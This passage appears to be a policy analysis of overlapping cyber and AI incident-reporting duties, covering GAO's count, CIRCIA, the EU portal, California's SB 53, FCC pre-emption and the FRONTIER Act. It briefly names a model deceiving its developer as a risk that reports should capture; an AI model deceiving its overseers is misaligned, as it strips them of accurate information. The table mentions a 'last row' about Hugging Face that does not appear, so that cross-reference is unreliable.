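The two regimes had different thresholds, so the gap didn't prove that any company had broken the rules. Two reports from the same company are a weak check on its honesty but a better check on whether each rule covers the events it should. With a single list, officials would have found it harder to see what NERC's threshold excluded.

Power companies can now use the department's form for both reports, which saves them some work while keeping the two thresholds separate. When the vehicle safety agency ended duplicate crash reports, it also kept part of their benefit, because a second company must still report if it has different information.

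### How much duplication there is

GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026) counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies. Eighty require companies to report information, and 48 require incident reports. Fifteen of those 48 apply to financial services alone.

GAO called rules potentially duplicative if they required the same type of report. It did not establish that any company had to send the same facts twice, so the count doesn't measure how much duplication there is. For example, three of the fifteen financial regulations come from a single rule that the banking regulators issued together in 2021, and each bank notifies only its own regulator.

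Companies' own accounts are better evidence that the problem is real. At a July 2026 GAO panel, participants from financial services described reporting one incident to the credit union regulator within 72 hours and to the securities regulator within four business days, under different definitions. But Ampyx Cyber points out that only one or two of the panel's six members said this. On earlier panels, several participants told GAO that reporting to many agencies left them less time to respond to the incident. This is the best argument for merging incident reports, because they are due when the company's experts are busiest.

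In September 2023, the Department of Homeland Security made eight recommendations for harmonising cyber reports, including a model definition of a reportable incident and common deadlines. As of May 2026, it hadn't reported on their status, according to GAO. A forum meant for regulators to coordinate their rules hadn't been active since late 2024.

### The federal rule for critical infrastructure

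In 2022 Congress passed a law, known as CIRCIA, that will create another report but may also help reduce duplication. Companies that run critical infrastructure will have to tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. Under the law's recognition clause, a company needn't report to CISA if it already has to give another federal agency substantially similar information within a substantially similar time, and the two agencies have agreed to share it. CISA should therefore still get the facts. CISA has said it will explore this option for financial companies.

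The duty hasn't started. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline of October 2025 to finish it. The final version went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026 and was still there on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Many commenters had asked for a narrower, less burdensome rule that fit better with other reports. The National Cyber Director said "a lot of attention" had gone into improving that fit, as quoted in Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* warned that the administration's drive to reduce burdens could delay the rule and affect its scope.

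Harmonising can therefore leave regulators without information before it saves any work. More than four years after the law passed, most private companies can still choose whether to tell CISA about an attack. It's hard to say how much of the delay comes from trying to avoid duplication, since a lapse in government funding also held up the rule.

A shared collection of reports can also help officials notice patterns they might miss if each regulator had only one report. In November CISA began using a more detailed form, which asks companies to describe an attack in standard terms. The agency expects this to help it link related attacks that would otherwise look like separate incidents.

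### Europe's single entry point

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a portal, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency, for incident reports under five laws, including those on data protection, network security and financial firms' computer systems. The AI Act wasn't among the five, so a developer whose model caused a serious incident by leaking personal data could still have to report separately to the AI Office.

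The portal would pass reports on to the authorities that already receive them, so they should lose little information because of it. But the same proposal that removes duplicate reports would also loosen the duty to tell data protection authorities about leaks. Companies must now report a leak within 72 hours unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Under the proposal, they would have 96 hours and would report only leaks likely to cause a high risk. This may be sensible if the authorities can't read all the minor reports, but it would give them less information, whereas the portal might not.

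The proposal isn't law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The package still includes a new approach to reporting cyber and data incidents (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). The member states will next negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*), so the thresholds and deadlines could still change.

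### California's recognition clause

California's AI law, SB 53, allows developers to follow a federal standard for incident reporting in place of the state's. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's and it is intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer that declares to the office that it will use the designated standard can then comply with the state's incident rule by meeting that standard. If the developer fails to meet it, it breaks California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops qualifying.

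This protects the threshold well, but California may not get the reports, because the law expressly allows the office to designate a federal regime that sends nothing to the state. State officials could then learn of an incident only if a federal agency chose to tell them, and their annual summary for legislators might have no incidents to count. New York's law avoids this by requiring developers to send the state a copy. That takes a developer a few minutes, so California saved developers very little work by giving up a lot of information.

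No general federal law requires AI incident reports, so the office has little to designate now. One candidate is the voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published in October, since California's clause covers guidance documents. The guidance includes near misses, which the state's law mostly leaves out. If the office designated it, the guidance would become binding on any developer that opted in. But the office might reasonably decide that voluntary guidance isn't equivalent to a legal duty.

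### The executive order and the FCC

Recognition leaves the choice with the state. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that sought to remove that choice. The order told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadband networks, to open a proceeding to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

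The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that an executive order can't override state law by itself, and that companies must keep obeying state laws unless a court strikes them down. The FCC would need authority from Congress to override them. Its express power to do so covers state rules that stop companies from providing telecommunications services, and it's hard to see how a duty to report AI incidents does that.

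A week after the order, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, joined 23 attorneys general in a letter opposing pre-emption (federal law overriding state law) by the FCC. The letter answered a September 2025 FCC inquiry into whether state AI laws were obstructing telecommunications. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025), the attorneys general argued that the inquiry was too vague to support a rule, that the FCC has no authority over information services such as AI, and that pre-emption would make it harder for states to protect their residents. The privacy group EPIC (2026) made similar arguments in its filings.

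Bonta's office adds that states are often the first to receive consumers' complaints. That is a good reason to keep state fraud laws, but a weaker reason for states to receive reports of catastrophic risk, because consumers won't complain about problems such as a model deceiving its developer. A state can make a stronger case for those reports by arguing that its emergency services need to hear quickly about a danger to its residents.

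The FCC doesn't seem to have adopted any such standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (November 29, 2026) did not include one among the past year's main attempts to override state AI laws, which it listed as the executive order, a White House framework for legislation and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission.

### The bills in Congress

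Congress has the power to preempt state AI laws, which the FCC probably lacks, but it hasn't used it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. California passed SB 53 two months later, and New York and Illinois followed.

The leading bill is now the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Obernolte's office lists incident reports, risk-management frameworks and independent audits among the bill's requirements. The original text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. That wording doesn't make clear whether existing state laws would survive.

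On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would leave in place state laws that protect people more than the federal one. She hadn't released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two committees on introduction. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that haven't passed will lapse in January, when the new Congress begins with Democrats controlling the House.

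The details vary widely across proposals. A House draft from June would have combined disclosure of catastrophic risks with a three-year ban on state laws aimed at AI model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Another bill, described in LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), has one Republican sponsor and is also in committee.

### The case for a single duty

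Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, wants one national approach that companies can follow in every state. At a panel on December 1, he warned that conflicting definitions create uncertainty and that the costs fall hardest on small businesses, some of which might withdraw from certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

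These are reasonable worries about state AI laws in general, which number in the hundreds if one counts rules on hiring, health care and chatbots. They apply much less to reports on the most advanced models, because hardly any small business can afford to train one. CCIA's estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 doesn't show what these reports cost either, because it covers state AI laws of every kind. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that CCIA's economist expects from faster adoption of AI.

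Duplicate incident reports probably cost little. If each filing took 20 hours at $500 an hour (made-up figures), a developer that reported one incident to California, New York and the two Illinois offices would spend $40,000, and a single report would save it $30,000. None of the known incidents of 2026 would have met the states' triggers, so a single report would have saved nothing on those. Lawyers must still check three sets of rules while engineers are trying to contain a failure, and a single clear duty would help with that. Merging the frameworks and audits might save more.

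### Which rules the standard copies

A national standard can eliminate duplicate reports without depriving regulators of information if its drafters match the strictest state on every requirement and the states get copies of the reports. If the drafters match the most lenient state instead, they remove reports and checks that only some states had required.

| | Most lenient state | Strictest state | Loss from copying the most lenient |
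|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days (California) | 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | Up to 12 days of warning |
| Outside audit | None (California, New York) | Every year (Illinois) | A check on whether developers follow their own frameworks |
| Incident trigger | Mostly actual harm | Nearly the same | Almost nothing |

The three states have almost the same trigger, so even a strict federal copy would also miss cases like the break-in at Hugging Face (last row). Congress could instead adopt the broader definitions in the October guidance. Officials would then learn more from the merged duty than from all the state duties combined.

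However, it isn't always clear which rule is strictest. One state might want deaths reported within a day, while another allows a month but includes near misses. To keep the stricter part of each, the drafters would have to combine the first state's deadline with the second state's threshold. The revised FRONTIER Act has a similar problem, because someone must decide whether a state law with a lower threshold and a longer deadline is "more protective".

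Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, told the December panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. States that are allowed to go further can correct a weak national rule. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he objected to a three-year ban on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". A ban would have stopped New York and Illinois from setting shorter deadlines than California, as they did within about a year of its law.

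The drawback is that companies could still face several different duties, the situation Schruers wants to end. Congress could reduce that burden by combining a federal minimum with a single portal. A developer would file one federal report and answer extra questions only where a state asks for more, and the portal would send copies to the states entitled to them. Each extra copy adds to the risk of a leak, so the states would need to protect the reports as carefully as the federal agency does.
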